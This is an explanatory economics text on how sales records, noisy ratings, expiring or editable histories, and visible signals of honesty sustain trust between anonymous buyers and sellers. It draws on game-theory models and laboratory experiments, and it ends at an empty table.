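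Over the 15 sales, the opportunist earns 740 on average, compared with 560 if he had cheated the first buyer. An honest seller earns about 733. When buyers pay without looking at records, an opportunist earns 20 more than an honest seller in every sale, or 300 in total. An accurate record therefore removes most of the advantage that allowed opportunists to displace honest sellers.

Reputation can work even when every buyer knows what type of seller he faces. Kreps and Wilson credit the economist Paul Milgrom with observing that similar results hold when every rival knows that the store dislikes fighting but is not certain that the other rivals know it. The store may then keep fighting in case some rivals don't know. Trade unravels from the last sale only if everyone knows that the seller is an opportunist, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on, which is a strong assumption to make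 about strangers.

### Punishment by the whole market

Michihiro Kandori asked in 1992 whether people who meet at random, without names or records, could still deter cheating. A victim cannot recognise the cheat to punish him, but she can stop trusting everyone. Duffy, Xie and Lee (2011), in *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers*, describe how his argument applies to the trust game. Buyers pay and sellers deliver until something goes wrong. A buyer who has been cheated stops buying from anyone, and a seller who has cheated, or whom a buyer has refused, cheats from then on. Distrust spreads from person to person and eventually reaches the seller who started it, so a seller who cares enough about the future does not cheat in the first place.

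This threat fails in all but the smallest markets because a cheated buyer would not want to carry it out. Suppose there are ten sellers and one has cheated her. If she pays a seller at random, she has a nine in ten chance of getting her item, which is worth 45 on average, more than the 35 she keeps by refusing. She would therefore go on buying. With the running example's payoffs, she would stop only if there were three sellers or fewer. Kandori noted that large groups need extreme payoffs and that a single lapse ends trade for good. In 1994, Glenn Ellison solved much of this by adding a random public event after which everyone starts trusting again.

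Duffy and colleagues tested the idea in the laboratory under favorable conditions. They used groups of only six people, randomly pairing three first movers with three second movers in each round, and the game continued after each round with probability 0.8. They chose payoffs for which, in theory, the threat of spreading distrust is strong enough to sustain trust. Even so, first movers trusted, and second movers repaid them, only about a third of the time. The rates were about the same when everybody knew that the game would last exactly five rounds, where the threat cannot work.

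Both rates rose significantly when first movers could see the second mover's full record. They rose even when first movers had to pay a small fee to see it, and only about a quarter paid. Second movers could not tell who had looked, so any first mover they faced might know their record.

With an accurate record, buyers can refuse sellers who have cheated others and still buy from sellers with clean records, so nobody has to punish innocent sellers. A buyer refuses a known cheater because paying him would be a bad bet. She loses nothing by refusing, so she doesn't have to be acting for the good of other buyers.

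Records are harder to interpret if buyers can cheat as well. Bolton and Ockenfels (2008), in *The Limits of Trust in Economic Transactions*, discuss a game in which people take turns to do each other costly favors. Someone who refuses a favor to a selfish person looks selfish in the record, so a reader must also check the other person's record, and so on. Kandori's solution was to condense this chain of records into one label. Bolton and Ockenfels describe a test in which players kept a good label if they gave to people with good labels and refused people with bad ones. In theory these labels are enough to keep everyone giving and simple records of what others did are not, but in the laboratory people gave significantly less with the labels than with the simple records. A sale in which only the seller can cheat avoids the problem, because his deliveries alone show whether he was honest.

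### Testing reputation in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the idea that opportunists imitate honest people until near the end of the game. In each round, a lender decided whether to make a loan, and the borrower then decided whether to repay. The same borrower played eight rounds in a row. The experimenters set the payoffs so that most borrowers earned more by keeping the money, but with a small, known probability a borrower earned more by repaying. In theory, even borrowers who earned more by keeping the money should repay in early rounds and default increasingly often later.

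Behavior came close to this pattern. Camerer and Weigelt could explain most of the remaining differences by assuming that lenders added a "homemade prior" of about 17 per cent, a belief that some borrowers would repay even when it cost them money. In the running example, this belief would be just enough to keep buyers paying until about five sales from the end, even if the experimenter had put no honest sellers into the market.

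Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, obtained similar results with the same payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, however, behavior changed in a way that the theory did not predict and homemade priors could not explain. The homemade prior they estimated from their own data also did not match the 17 per cent.

The prediction may fail partly because it is so strange. Suppose delivering costs the seller 25 instead of 20. The buyer's break-even belief is still 0.7, so opportunists near the end should deliver as often as before. But buyers should pay more often, with probability 5/7 instead of 4/7, because an opportunist would stay willing to deliver only if the chance of another sale were higher. Real buyers who hear that cheating has become more tempting may well pay less often. The experiments support the broad pattern of honesty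 early and cheating late, but not the exact odds near the end.

Bolton and colleagues then tested shared records directly, using the running example with one point worth one cent. They recruited 144 students at Penn State University, 48 for each of three markets, and ran each market for 30 rounds. Everyone knew the number of rounds in advance, and each student bought in half of them and sold in the other half. In the market of strangers, nobody bought from the same person twice, and buyers knew nothing about the seller's past. In the market with records, students met in the same way, but the buyer saw a round-by-round list of whether the seller had delivered. In the market of partners, the same two people traded for all 30 rounds.

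| Market | Buyers who paid | Sellers who delivered when paid | Completed trades, as a share of all possible ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 37% | 39% | 14% |
| Strangers with records | 56% | 73% | 41% |
| Partners | 83% | 87% | 74% |

Among strangers, buying started fairly high and then collapsed. *Trust among Internet Traders*, by Bolton and colleagues, reports a buying rate of 0.04 per cent in the last round. This must be a misprint, because each round had only 24 buyers, so a single purchase would make about 4 per cent. Their longer article on the experiment gives no number for that round. A third of the students in this market (16 of 48) ended up with less than they would have had if nobody had ever bought anything, while no student in the market with records did.

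Two findings show that records worked through the prospect of future sales. Buyers paid 65 per cent of sellers who had delivered last time, but only 33 per cent of those who had not. Trade with records held up until the last two rounds and then collapsed, as it did among partners. Sellers who delivered purely out of fairness would have had no reason to stop at the end. Some sellers did deliver in the final rounds, so there were honest types too.

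The effect was still much smaller than the theory implies. Each student sold 15 times, so if 37 per cent of them were honest, the calculation above would give 88 per cent of possible trades instead of 41. One reason is that many sellers did not think far enough ahead. Among sellers with records who received an order in the first round, when their record was worth the most, about 40 per cent kept the money. This was a mistake, because sellers who delivered more often earned more overall.

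### Why partners did better than shared records

Game theorists had no reason to expect the gap between 56 and 83 per cent of buyers paying. A seller who cheats loses business if later buyers know about it, and it should not matter whether the later buyer is the one he cheated. Bolton and colleagues illustrate this with a buyer who always forgets her last purchase. A list that reminds her restores the seller's incentive to be honest, and it would work just as well if it described what he did to someone else. Kreps and Wilson likewise found the same result whether the chain store faced many rivals once each or one rival many times.

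In the experiment, however, a seller had no record until a buyer took the risk of paying first. In the market with records, paying a seller without one brought the buyer 31 cents on average, less than the 35 she would have had by keeping her money. Paying a seller who had delivered last time brought 40 cents, so a sensible buyer would have let others try out new sellers. In a partnership, a buyer who tries out a new seller uses the information herself in later rounds, and new partners delivered often enough to bring in 40 cents on average. Buyers paid 93 per cent of new partners, compared with 77 per cent of new sellers in the market with records.

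This problem doesn't arise in the theory, because every seller there delivers at first, so the first buyer takes no risk and learns nothing. If some sellers cheat early, because they are either shortsighted or determined to cheat, a clean record becomes valuable evidence, but too few buyers take the risk needed to produce it.

Sellers in the market with records also gained less from being honest than sellers who traded repeatedly with the same buyer. A buyer who had recently lost her money to one seller became less willing to pay others, including those with good records. Part of the benefit of delivering therefore went to the next seller the customer met, whereas a seller with a fixed partner kept that benefit himself.

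Bolton and Ockenfels report a later experiment in which each buyer chose between two sellers. Competition almost always increased trust and delivery in markets with records, and when it was strong enough, partners lost most of their advantage. Letting sellers also compete on price made little difference. Buyers usually refused to deal with a seller who had a bad record, even at a large discount, so price competition did little to weaken the incentive to deliver.

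### If every seller can be tempted

The theory of reputation in trade with a known end assumes that some sellers deliver no matter what. Such sellers may not exist, since a large enough gain might tempt anyone. Without them to imitate, it is unclear what an opportunist gains by appearing honest.

*Trust and betrayals* (Pei, 2021) models a market in which every seller gains by cheating, but buyers do not know how much. The seller trades forever, while each buyer buys once and sees the seller's whole record. Suppose the price is 35, and delivering costs low-cost sellers 10 and high-cost sellers 20, which they save if they cheat. A high-cost seller can benefit from being taken for a low-cost one, even though a low-cost seller would also rather not deliver.

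Pei works out the most that each kind of seller can earn if he is very patient. A cheap seller can earn at most 60 per sale, which he gets by always delivering (35 + 35 − 10). Buyers pay only if they think he may deliver, so always delivering is one of his best plans, and he can earn no more than it brings him. An expensive seller's limit is higher than the 50 he would get by always delivering, because buyers break even, and so will pay, when a seller delivers in 70 per cent of sales. If buyers pay a fraction x of the time and a cheap seller delivers in 70 per cent of those sales, he earns 35 + 28x, where 35 is what he would have without trade. Since he cannot earn more than 60, x is at most 25/28, or about 89 per cent. An expensive seller with the same record earns 35 + 21x, so his limit is 53.75.

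The advantage over 50 is modest, but it comes from reputation alone. It grows as the cost to the cheap sellers falls. When that cost is close to zero, the expensive seller can earn almost 56, which is what he would get if he could commit in advance to delivering exactly 70 per cent of the time. Imitating sellers who are almost never tempted is therefore nearly as useful as imitating unconditionally honest ones.

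Pei's sellers build up a good record, use it up and rebuild it, whereas the opportunist in the earlier theory delivers until the last few sales and never recovers once he has cheated. Buyers become more confident that a seller's costs are low each time he delivers, and less confident each time he fails to. A high-cost seller cheats more often than a low-cost one, and he cheats for certain when his reputation is close to perfect. Buyers eventually refuse a seller of either kind who has cheated too often. In an earlier version of the paper that allows any number of cost levels, Pei (2020) shows that when sellers do as well as they can, those whose costs are between the lowest and the highest deliver in about 70 per cent of the sales in which buyers pay.

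Trade with such a seller continues, but the seller keeps nearly all of the benefit. At a delivery rate of 70 per cent, a purchase is worth 35 on average, exactly what the buyer had before.

Pei's results also describe only the best outcome for sellers, and outcomes with hardly any trade remain possible. Pei points out that adding unconditionally honest sellers to an endless market of this kind would not rule out these outcomes, because a seller cannot show how he behaves until somebody pays him. If buyers expect from the start to lose their money, they refuse to buy, and no record forms.

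## What happens to reputation when the record is noisy, short or editable

An accurate record keeps an opportunist delivering because a single cheat permanently reveals his type. Real records are rarely that accurate. Parcels go missing, customers blame sellers for couriers' mistakes, platforms drop old ratings, and some sellers pay customers to withdraw bad ones. Theorists have proved that a patient seller profits from a good reputation despite noise, that noise eventually destroys that reputation, and that some markets work better with worse records. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of record and different time spans.

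Suppose each sale leaves a good or bad mark and one mark in ten is wrong. A seller who delivers gets a good mark 90 per cent of the time, and a seller who keeps the money gets one 10 per cent of the time. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring.

### A patient seller can live with noise

In a market with no honest types, buyers can deter cheating only by refusing sellers with bad marks. An opportunist who keeps the money without delivering gains an extra 20 and is 80 percentage points more likely to get a bad mark. To deter him, a bad mark must cost him at least 25 in lost business, since 0.8 × 25 = 20. But one delivery in ten leaves a bad mark, and buyers cannot tell which bad marks are wrong. A seller who always delivers therefore loses 2.5 per sale on average, so he earns at most 47.5 instead of 50, however patient he is. If three marks in ten were wrong, a bad mark would have to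 cost him 50 and would follow three deliveries in ten. He would lose 15 per sale on average, which is all he gains from trading.

The seller can do better if some sellers are honest. In *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed that, in every equilibrium, a patient enough seller earns at least nearly as much as one who had committed to deliver, which here means nearly 50. The result requires that buyers see all past marks, that the marks differ on average between sellers who deliver and sellers who cheat, and that buyers think it at least possible that he is the honest type.

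In the proof, an opportunist delivers every time. A buyer refuses him only if she puts the chance of delivery below 70 per cent, so a buyer who refuses expects a good mark less than 66 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). In fact he gets good marks 90 per cent of the time. Buyers who use Bayes' rule cannot keep underestimating him, because each run of good marks makes them more confident that he always delivers.

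Olivier Gossner simplified the argument in 2011 with relative entropy, a measure of how far a forecast is from the truth. The buyers' total forecasting error over all sales is on average at most ln(1/q), where q is the share of honest sellers. Each mark that arrives while buyers would refuse adds at least 0.157 to that total. If 37 per cent of sellers are honest, ln(1/q) is 0.99, so on average at most about six marks arrive before buyers always pay. If only 1 per cent are honest, the limit is about 29.

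The argument works only if the record keeps gaining marks while buyers are suspicious, but when the buyer pays first, a refusal leaves no mark. The bound holds again if a few customers pay regardless of the record. If one customer in ten does, the seller loses at most about 57 sales on average because more careful customers refuse to buy. That is about 860 in lost earnings, or less than 0.1 per sale over 10,000 sales.

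### Why the reputation fades anyway

Fudenberg and Levine's bound concerns a seller's earnings, counted from his first sale. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) examines what buyers believe about him in the long run. It proves that when the record is noisy, no seller can permanently keep a reputation for behavior that would not be an equilibrium if buyers knew his type. Always delivering to buyers who always pay is such behavior, because an opportunist would do better to cheat them. Buyers who deal with an opportunist therefore eventually become almost certain that he is one.

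The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the seller is an opportunist and buyers never find out.

1. Buyers cannot predict which way their own belief will move, because Bayes' rule has already taken account of everything they know. A probability that moves without a predictable direction, and cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, must eventually settle down.
2. Once the belief has settled, new marks hardly change it. Marks do distinguish delivering from cheating, so they can be uninformative about the seller's type only if buyers expect both types to deliver.
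3. Buyers who expect delivery from both types pay. They go on paying after a bad mark, which they put down to error.
4. The opportunist sees the same marks as the buyers and can work out that one more bad mark would cost him almost nothing. He therefore cheats, which contradicts step 2.

Buyers' beliefs can therefore settle only when they are certain of the seller's type, and buyers who use Bayes' rule do not become certain of the wrong type. For example, if buyers think there is an 80 per cent chance that the seller is honest, and expect an opportunist to deliver 99 per cent of the time, a bad mark lowers that chance only to 79 per cent. No buyer would refuse him over that, so an opportunist has no reason to keep delivering 99 per cent of the time. When marks are accurate, the threat of losing his reputation remains effective however long he has been selling.

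Buyers who learn that a seller is not an honest type may still buy from him. Their situation is then the same as in a market without honest types, where the threat of exclusion can support trade that earns him up to 47.5, but trade can also collapse.

The two results are compatible because the bound gives most weight to early sales. For a seller with a discount factor of 0.999, everything after the 5,000th sale makes up less than 1 per cent of the value of his business at the start. He can earn nearly 50 on average and still eventually lose his reputation, because a loss that late barely reduces that value. The loss does matter to late buyers, whom the bound does not protect. A follow-up by the same three economists, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), shows that reputations also disappear when sellers cannot observe what buyers think of them.

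Mehmet Ekmekci showed in 2011 that a reputation can last indefinitely when buyers see only a limited part of the seller's past. With less evidence, buyers are less sure of the seller, so a new bad mark still changes their minds.

### When honest work looks bad

In the sale, the action that helps the buyer also makes the seller look honest. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) studies a case in which helping the customer can make an honest seller look dishonest. A motorist takes her car to a mechanic. Half of all cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants to make the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later motorists see which repairs he has made but not what the cars needed.

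In the running example, a motorist's payoff is 35 if she stays away, 50 after the right repair and 0 after the wrong one. Suppose that nine in ten mechanics are honest. If nobody kept records, she would get the right repair 95 per cent of the time. Her average payoff would be 47.5, which is more than 35, so she would hire a mechanic.

Now suppose that motorists see the record. A bad mechanic replaces engines twice as often as an honest one, so four replacements in a row lower the chance that a mechanic is honest from 90 per cent to 82, 69, 53 and then 36. Motorists hire him only if this chance is at least 40 per cent, so they stop after the fourth replacement. A single tune-up proves that he is honest, because a bad mechanic never does one.

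Suppose an honest mechanic has replaced three engines in a row and sees a fourth car that needs one. If he cares enough about future business, he does a tune-up instead. The motorist expects a tune-up whatever her car needs. That is the right repair only half the time and is worth 25 to her, so she stays away. Replacing the third engine would therefore end his business, so he refuses to do that one too. The same reasoning applies to the second engine and the first, so nobody hires him at all. As mechanics become more patient, the whole gain from trade disappears.

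In the lecture slides *Reputation in Markets*, Wolitzky (2024) classes the mechanic's problem as pandering, where reputation creates an incentive for the wrong kind of effort. Each motorist would rather let others try out the mechanic, like the buyers who faced new sellers in the laboratory. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses are avoidable when everyone involved takes a long view. An online seller could face a mild version of the problem if his record counted cancelled orders. An honest seller who notices a defect while packing should cancel, but he might ship the item anyway to protect his record.

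### Records that expire

Many records cover a limited period. American credit bureaus, for example, must remove a Chapter 7 bankruptcy from a person's file after ten years. Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, studied such records in a large market without honest types, where a buyer and seller meet only once. They found that an exact record of recent conduct destroys trade and a vaguer one restores it.

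Suppose a seller's discount factor is 0.9 and buyers see his last three periods, with nine marks in ten correct as before. Buyers plan to refuse anyone with a bad mark, so each bad mark shuts a seller out for three periods. For a seller with a clean record, the added risk of exclusion from cheating lowers his expected future payoff by 24, which is more than the 20 he could gain, so he delivers. If exclusion lasted only two periods, the expected loss would be 18 and he would cheat. Bhaskar and Thomas model the errors slightly differently, as occasional failures that the seller cannot help, but the logic is the same.

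Buyers themselves have to exclude sellers with bad marks, but each buyer cares only about her own purchase. How such a seller would behave if a buyer paid him depends on how old his mark is.

| Latest bad mark | Future value of delivering instead of cheating | What he does if paid |
|---|---|---|
| Last period | 7 | Cheats |
| Two periods ago | 15 | Cheats |
| Three periods ago | 24 | Delivers |
| None | 24 | Delivers |

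A new bad mark adds little to the exclusion of a seller whose mark is one period old, because most of his exclusion is still ahead of him. But a seller whose mark is three periods old is about to have a clean record and has as much to lose as anyone, so buyers who see the dates will buy from him. Exclusion then lasts only two periods, which is too short to stop sellers with clean records from cheating. In general, once buyers drop the last period of exclusion, the period before it becomes the last and they drop that too, until no exclusion remains.

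Now suppose that buyers see only whether a seller has had any bad mark in the last three periods, and that they all refuse sellers who have. Equal numbers of these sellers have marks that are one, two and three periods old, and only one of the three groups would deliver. Paying a seller with a bad record is then worth 50/3, or about 17, on average, so buyers keep refusing. At any time, 77 per cent of sellers have clean records. Nobody cheats in this outcome, so the rest have bad marks by mistake.

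Bhaskar and Thomas consider only equilibria that survive small private variations in each person's payoffs. This rules out equilibria in which buyers punish a seller only because they are exactly indifferent between paying and refusing. Such exact indifference is unlikely in a real market.

A vague record also works only if the purchase is not too attractive to buyers. If the item were worth 120 to the buyer, a one-in-three chance of delivery would be worth 40, and she would buy from sellers with bad records. Exclusion would then have to last longer. Alternatively, some buyers could take the risk. Sellers who cheated them would start their exclusion again, so the sellers most likely to cheat would make up a growing share of those with bad records, until buying from that group was no longer worthwhile.

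Credit markets offer evidence that lenders lose information when a record is erased. The 2018 version of Bhaskar and Thomas's *Community Enforcement of Trust* cites studies showing that people's credit scores jump and they borrow more once a bankruptcy leaves their file. In one study, the jump was equivalent to a fall in default risk from 32 to 29 per cent. Borrowers' behavior is unlikely to have changed that much at that moment, so the jump must come from the loss of information.

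Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, in *Memory and Markets*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their market each seller's quality changes over time whatever he does, so the problem is adverse selection without moral hazard. When average quality is low, unlimited records always lead to breakdown. After a bad rating, a seller looks no better than average until somebody buys from him again. Nobody will, so sellers drop out one after another. Deleting records can sustain trade, because a seller without a record may be a good one whose ratings have expired. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo find that positive records should be short and negative records long, but not permanent.

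### Counts without dates

Leaving out the order of a seller's past actions can also backfire. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei 2023, final version 2024) studies buyers who see only how many times a seller took each action in his last K periods, not in what order, and who don't know how long he has been in business. Some sellers always provide good service. Every buyer buys either a premium or a basic version, so each period adds to the record. Pei also assumes that good service costs the seller less when the buyer has chosen the premium version, for instance because it breaks down less often.

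Under these conditions a patient seller earns at least nearly as much as a committed one in every equilibrium, even if buyers see only his last action. This is surprising because one good action is weak evidence of a seller's type. But he gives up the least by providing good service when buyers trust him. If rebuilding a spotless record is worthwhile while buyers distrust him, keeping one is even more worthwhile while they trust him. An opportunist who gives up a spotless record therefore never rebuilds it. Nearly all the sellers with spotless records that buyers meet are about to provide good service again, so buyers trust them.

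Buyers are sure to do well only if K, the number of past periods the record covers, is small. A longer record lets more buyers see that a seller has cheated, but each of them has less reason to refuse him. Suppose buyers know that opportunists cheat in every Kth period. A buyer who sees one cheat in the last K periods knows that the seller is an opportunist, but because the record has no dates, she puts the chance that he cheats this time at only 1/K. In the running example, she breaks even if there is a 70 per cent chance that he won't cheat. If K is 3, that chance is about 67 per cent, so she refuses. If K is 4, it is 75 per cent, so she pays, and he can go on cheating one buyer in four.

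| Periods that buyers see | Cheats he can get away with | Average for each buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 50 |
| 4 | 1 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 35 |

With a record of ten periods, buyers can lose their entire gain from trade. This happens in the outcomes most favorable to cheating, and better ones may also exist. But Pei shows that when the record is short enough, the seller provides good service in almost every period of every equilibrium.

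Sellers' behavior depends on the assumption about costs. In a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, buyers see the exact order of recent actions, and cheating is more tempting when buyers trust the seller more. Sellers in this model build up a reputation, exploit it by cheating, and then rebuild it.

### Sellers who can edit their records

In Pei's (2025) *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, people can remove marks from their own records before the next partner sees them. The model has no honest types, and people cannot see a partner's age or which marks he has removed. Pei proves that in every equilibrium, people who stay in the market long enough almost never cooperate.

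Suppose that a seller can cheat and then pay the customer 2 to withdraw her complaint. He makes 68, and his record looks exactly as it did before. Cheating therefore need not reduce his future earnings, so he delivers only if a good mark would raise them enough. Delivering costs him 18, the 20 he could have kept minus the 2 he would have paid. With a discount factor of 0.9, a good mark has to raise the value of his future earnings by at least 20. That value can be at most 330 higher than it would be without trade, the gain from cheating in every sale forever, so it can rise by 20 at most 16 times. If he stays for 1,000 sales, he delivers in fewer than 2 per cent of them.

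Unlike in most models of reputation, a longer life in the market does not have the same effect here as greater patience, because the same few deliveries make up a smaller share of a longer-lived seller's sales.

A seller who can add good marks to his own record doesn't improve his prospects by earning them, so over time his prospects can only get worse. He delivers only if cheating would harm them more. If marks from real trades are sometimes wrong, delivering sometimes harms his prospects too, and after enough losses he has no prospects left to protect. If those marks are always right, buyers can trust sellers with no bad marks and refuse the rest. Fake good marks then do no damage, because a cheat cannot remove his bad mark.

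Cooperation is possible when people stay in the market neither too briefly nor too long. In a 2024 version of the paper, Pei describes an equilibrium for a game in which both sides can cheat. Players are either juniors, who have never cooperated, or seniors, who have cooperated at least once. Seniors cheat everyone, but juniors cooperate with them in order to become seniors. If people stay too long, there are too few juniors to cheat for becoming a senior to be worthwhile. The equilibrium also requires that players give up less by cooperating with a partner who cheats than with one who cooperates. The sale doesn't meet this condition, because a buyer gains from paying only when the seller delivers.

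Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, adds honest sellers, who always deliver and never remove anything from their records. An opportunist can remove any action from his record at a small cost, and buyers see only what remains. He tries to build a reputation, and once his good record is long enough, he earns more than a committed seller would. Yet if sellers stay in the market for a long time, his earnings counted from when he enters are close to what he would have without trade, even if nearly all sellers are honest.

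A short record looks suspicious when sellers can delete their history. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 sellers are honest and that a seller makes 1,000 sales on average. At any moment, only about one honest seller is new. If all 100 opportunists have deleted their records, a buyer who meets a seller with an empty record should put the chance that the seller is honest at about 1 per cent, although 90 per cent of sellers are. Buyers distrust honest newcomers because older opportunists have hidden their records. The longer sellers stay, the longer a record they need before buyers trust them, but an opportunist will deliver only a limited number of times to earn that trust.

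Buyers can trust newcomers only if some opportunists give up at the start and leave their bad marks in view. A known opportunist earns no more than he would without trade, so opportunists would give up only if pretending to be honest paid no better. The possibility of removing bad marks therefore makes sellers lose nearly all of what a good name is worth. Buyers lose almost nothing beyond what the opportunists would have taken anyway, because most of their purchases are from honest sellers with long records.

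In the first draft of the paper, Pei asks whether honest sellers could solve the problem by showing only part of their record, so that short records would look less suspicious. This helps only if the share of honest sellers is high enough that buyers would pay without any information. Below that break-even share, no such policy raises a long-lived seller's earnings much above the no-trade level.

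### When the buyer has something to hide

A precise record can also change the behavior it is meant to reveal. In Dilmé (2025), *Repeated trade with imperfect information about previous transactions*, the buyer rather than the seller has a hidden type, which is a high or low willingness to pay. At every moment he meets a new seller, who sees a noisy history of his purchases, such as internet cookies might provide, and then names a price. The model has no cheating, but the buyer wants to hide that he would pay more.

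If sellers see nothing of a buyer's history, each charges whatever price is best for a single sale. If they see all of it perfectly, buyers refuse high prices, because accepting one would show later sellers that they would accept it again, and sellers end up asking the low price. Between these extremes, Dilmé finds that a more accurate signal of the buyer's history leads buyers with high and low willingness to pay to behave more alike. Either sellers offer the low price more often, which both types accept, so a purchase reveals little, or buyers with a high willingness to pay sometimes turn down high prices, so a refusal reveals little.

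Buyers tend to benefit from more accurate tracking, because it makes them more guarded and sellers have to offer more discounts. When the signal is inaccurate, making it less accurate raises prices and reduces trade. When it is accurate, the effect on trade is less clear, because a less accurate signal also leads to fewer wasteful refusals. In the sale of books, a seller who wants to look honest has to deliver, which creates value, but here a buyer who wants to look poor has to refuse to buy, which destroys value.

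### Which noise does harm

A mark keeps an opportunist honest only if delivering raises his chance of a good mark enough that the business he saves is worth more than the 20 he could take by not delivering. It must also be in the next buyer's own interest to refuse him after a bad mark, which means she must expect him to deliver less than 70 per cent of the time.

Errors in the record of a sale directly weaken the seller's incentive to deal honestly, and a seller who can erase his bad marks has almost no such incentive. The mechanic has an incentive to choose the wrong repair, because the right one can leave a worse mark on his record.

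Vagueness about when a seller cheated mainly affects the buyer's decision, and the effect depends on which sellers she might be dealing with. Two in three of the sellers whom Bhaskar and Thomas group together would cheat, so she stays away. In Pei's case, three in four sellers with one cheat in the last four periods would deliver, so she pays and the cheating continues. A fading reputation also fails to deter cheating, because nearly everyone with a long good record and one new bad mark is expected to deliver.

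With the running example's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, an undated three-period record is long enough to make cheating unprofitable and short enough that one bad mark still deters buyers. Less patient sellers would have to be excluded for longer to make cheating unprofitable, but buyers might overlook a single cheat in a record that long.

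## How a noisy signal of the seller's type can restore trade

A sales record can keep a seller honest if he hopes to make more sales, but someone with one used book to sell has no record and expects no later customers. A buyer who knows only the share of honest sellers, q, keeps her money if q is below 0.7. But she may learn something about this particular seller, such as from a hesitant answer or a friend's opinion of him. Such a noisy signal can restore trade even if it is often wrong, as long as honest sellers make a good impression sufficiently more often than opportunists do.

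### A conscience that shows

The economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his hostage. The hostage promises not to go to the police, but both know that he will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free, so the kidnapper reluctantly kills him. Schelling suggested that the hostage confess to a crime of his own, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he talked.

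Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that a conscience can also restore trade. Someone who would feel bad enough about breaking a promise keeps it even when breaking it would benefit him. If other people can see this about him, they will make deals with him that they would refuse to make with others. Frank's example is blushing, which is embarrassing when it reveals a lie but a great advantage to a person who needs to be trusted. The argument only requires that people can read faces somewhat better than chance, which experiments can test.

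The Japanese-language review *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野, 2021) gives a numerical example of Frank's model. Two people can form a full partnership, in which either can cheat, or a limited one, in which cheating is impossible. In the limited partnership, each person gets 2. In the full one, two honest people get 3 each and two dishonest people get 2 each. If a dishonest person is paired with an honest one, the dishonest person gets 4 and the honest person gets 1.

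Everyone gives off signs that add up to a score. Honest people average 3 and dishonest people 2, but chance moves each score up or down by as much as 2. Dishonest people therefore score between 0 and 4 and honest people between 1 and 5. A score above 4 proves honesty, and a score below 1 proves dishonesty. Everyone wants a partner with a high score, so people end up with partners whose scores are similar to their own.

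When almost everyone is dishonest, only people who score above 4 form full partnerships. About 14 per cent of honest people score that high, and they earn 3 while everyone else earns 2. Honest people average 2.14 against 2 for the dishonest, so honesty spreads. When almost everyone is honest, people accept any partner who scores above 1. About 86 per cent of dishonest people do, and they earn 4. Dishonest people then average 3.7 against 3 for the honest, so dishonesty spreads. The population therefore settles at a mixture of the two types.

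The same scores can be applied to sales at the running example's prices. As honest sellers become more common, buyers lower the score they require, which allows more opportunists to sell. The two types earn the same when buyers require a score of about 2.5, which 70 per cent of honest sellers and 30 per cent of opportunists reach. An honest seller then gains 15 in 70 per cent of his encounters, and an opportunist gains 35 in 30 per cent of his, so each gains 10.5 on average. Buyers require 2.5 when about 70 per cent of sellers are honest. The market moves towards that mixture from any starting point, however few honest sellers there are, because opportunists cannot get the highest scores.

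### When a buyer should act on the signal

Güth and colleagues study a simpler signal that is either good or bad. It might come from long acquaintance, a detective or the seller's looks. An honest seller produces a good signal with probability a, and an opportunist produces one with probability b.

Suppose that a is 0.8, b is 0.2 and half of all sellers are honest. Of 100 sellers, 40 honest ones and 10 opportunists get good signals. A seller with a good signal is therefore honest with probability 0.8, and buying from him is worth 40 on average, more than the 35 the buyer keeps by refusing. Of the 50 sellers with bad signals only 10 are honest, so buying from one of them is worth 10. Without the signal, buying would be worth 25, so nobody would buy.

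The general rule is easiest to state in odds. The buyer gains 15 from an honest seller and loses 35 to an opportunist, so she should buy if there are more than 35/15, or 2.33, honest sellers for every opportunist. Before she sees the signal, the odds are q/(1 − q). Bayes' rule multiplies them by a/b after a good signal and by (1 − a)/(1 − b) after a bad one. She should therefore

buy after a good signal if q/(1 − q) × a/b > 35/15, and

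refuse after a bad signal if q/(1 − q) × (1 − a)/(1 − b) < 35/15.

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the first condition holds when q is above 0.37 and the second when q is below 0.90. The signal affects the buyer's choice only between these limits. If there are fewer honest sellers, she never buys, because even a good signal leaves too much doubt. If there are more, she attributes a bad signal to error and always buys. The range is narrower for a weaker signal. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, buyers act on the signal only when q is between 0.61 and 0.78.

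Buyers who dislike betrayal will act on a good signal only if a larger share of sellers are honest. For a buyer who dislikes it as much as the Americans in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment, the minimum share for the 0.8/0.2 signal rises from 0.37 to about 0.50.

### When the signal rewards honesty

A signal that persuades buyers can still favor cheating. When q is below 0.7, buyers without a signal refuse everyone, and buyers who use one pay only sellers with good signals. An honest seller who meets such a buyer makes a sale with probability a and gains 15 from it, or 15a on average. An opportunist gains 35 with probability b, or 35b. Honesty pays better only if

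15a > 35b, that is, if a/b > 35/15.

The 0.8/0.2 signal passes this test, since honest sellers gain 12 on average and opportunists 7, but the 0.6/0.4 signal fails it, since honest sellers gain 9 and opportunists 14. Suppose 65 per cent of sellers are honest and buyers start using the 0.6/0.4 signal. Trade begins, because a seller with a good signal is honest with probability 0.74. But opportunists earn more than honest sellers, so their share grows until fewer than 61 per cent of sellers are honest and buyers stop buying.

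| Probability of a good signal (honest, opportunist) | Buyers act on it when q is between | Most it is worth to a buyer, per purchase | Honest seller's average gain when q is below 0.7 | Opportunist's average gain when q is below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
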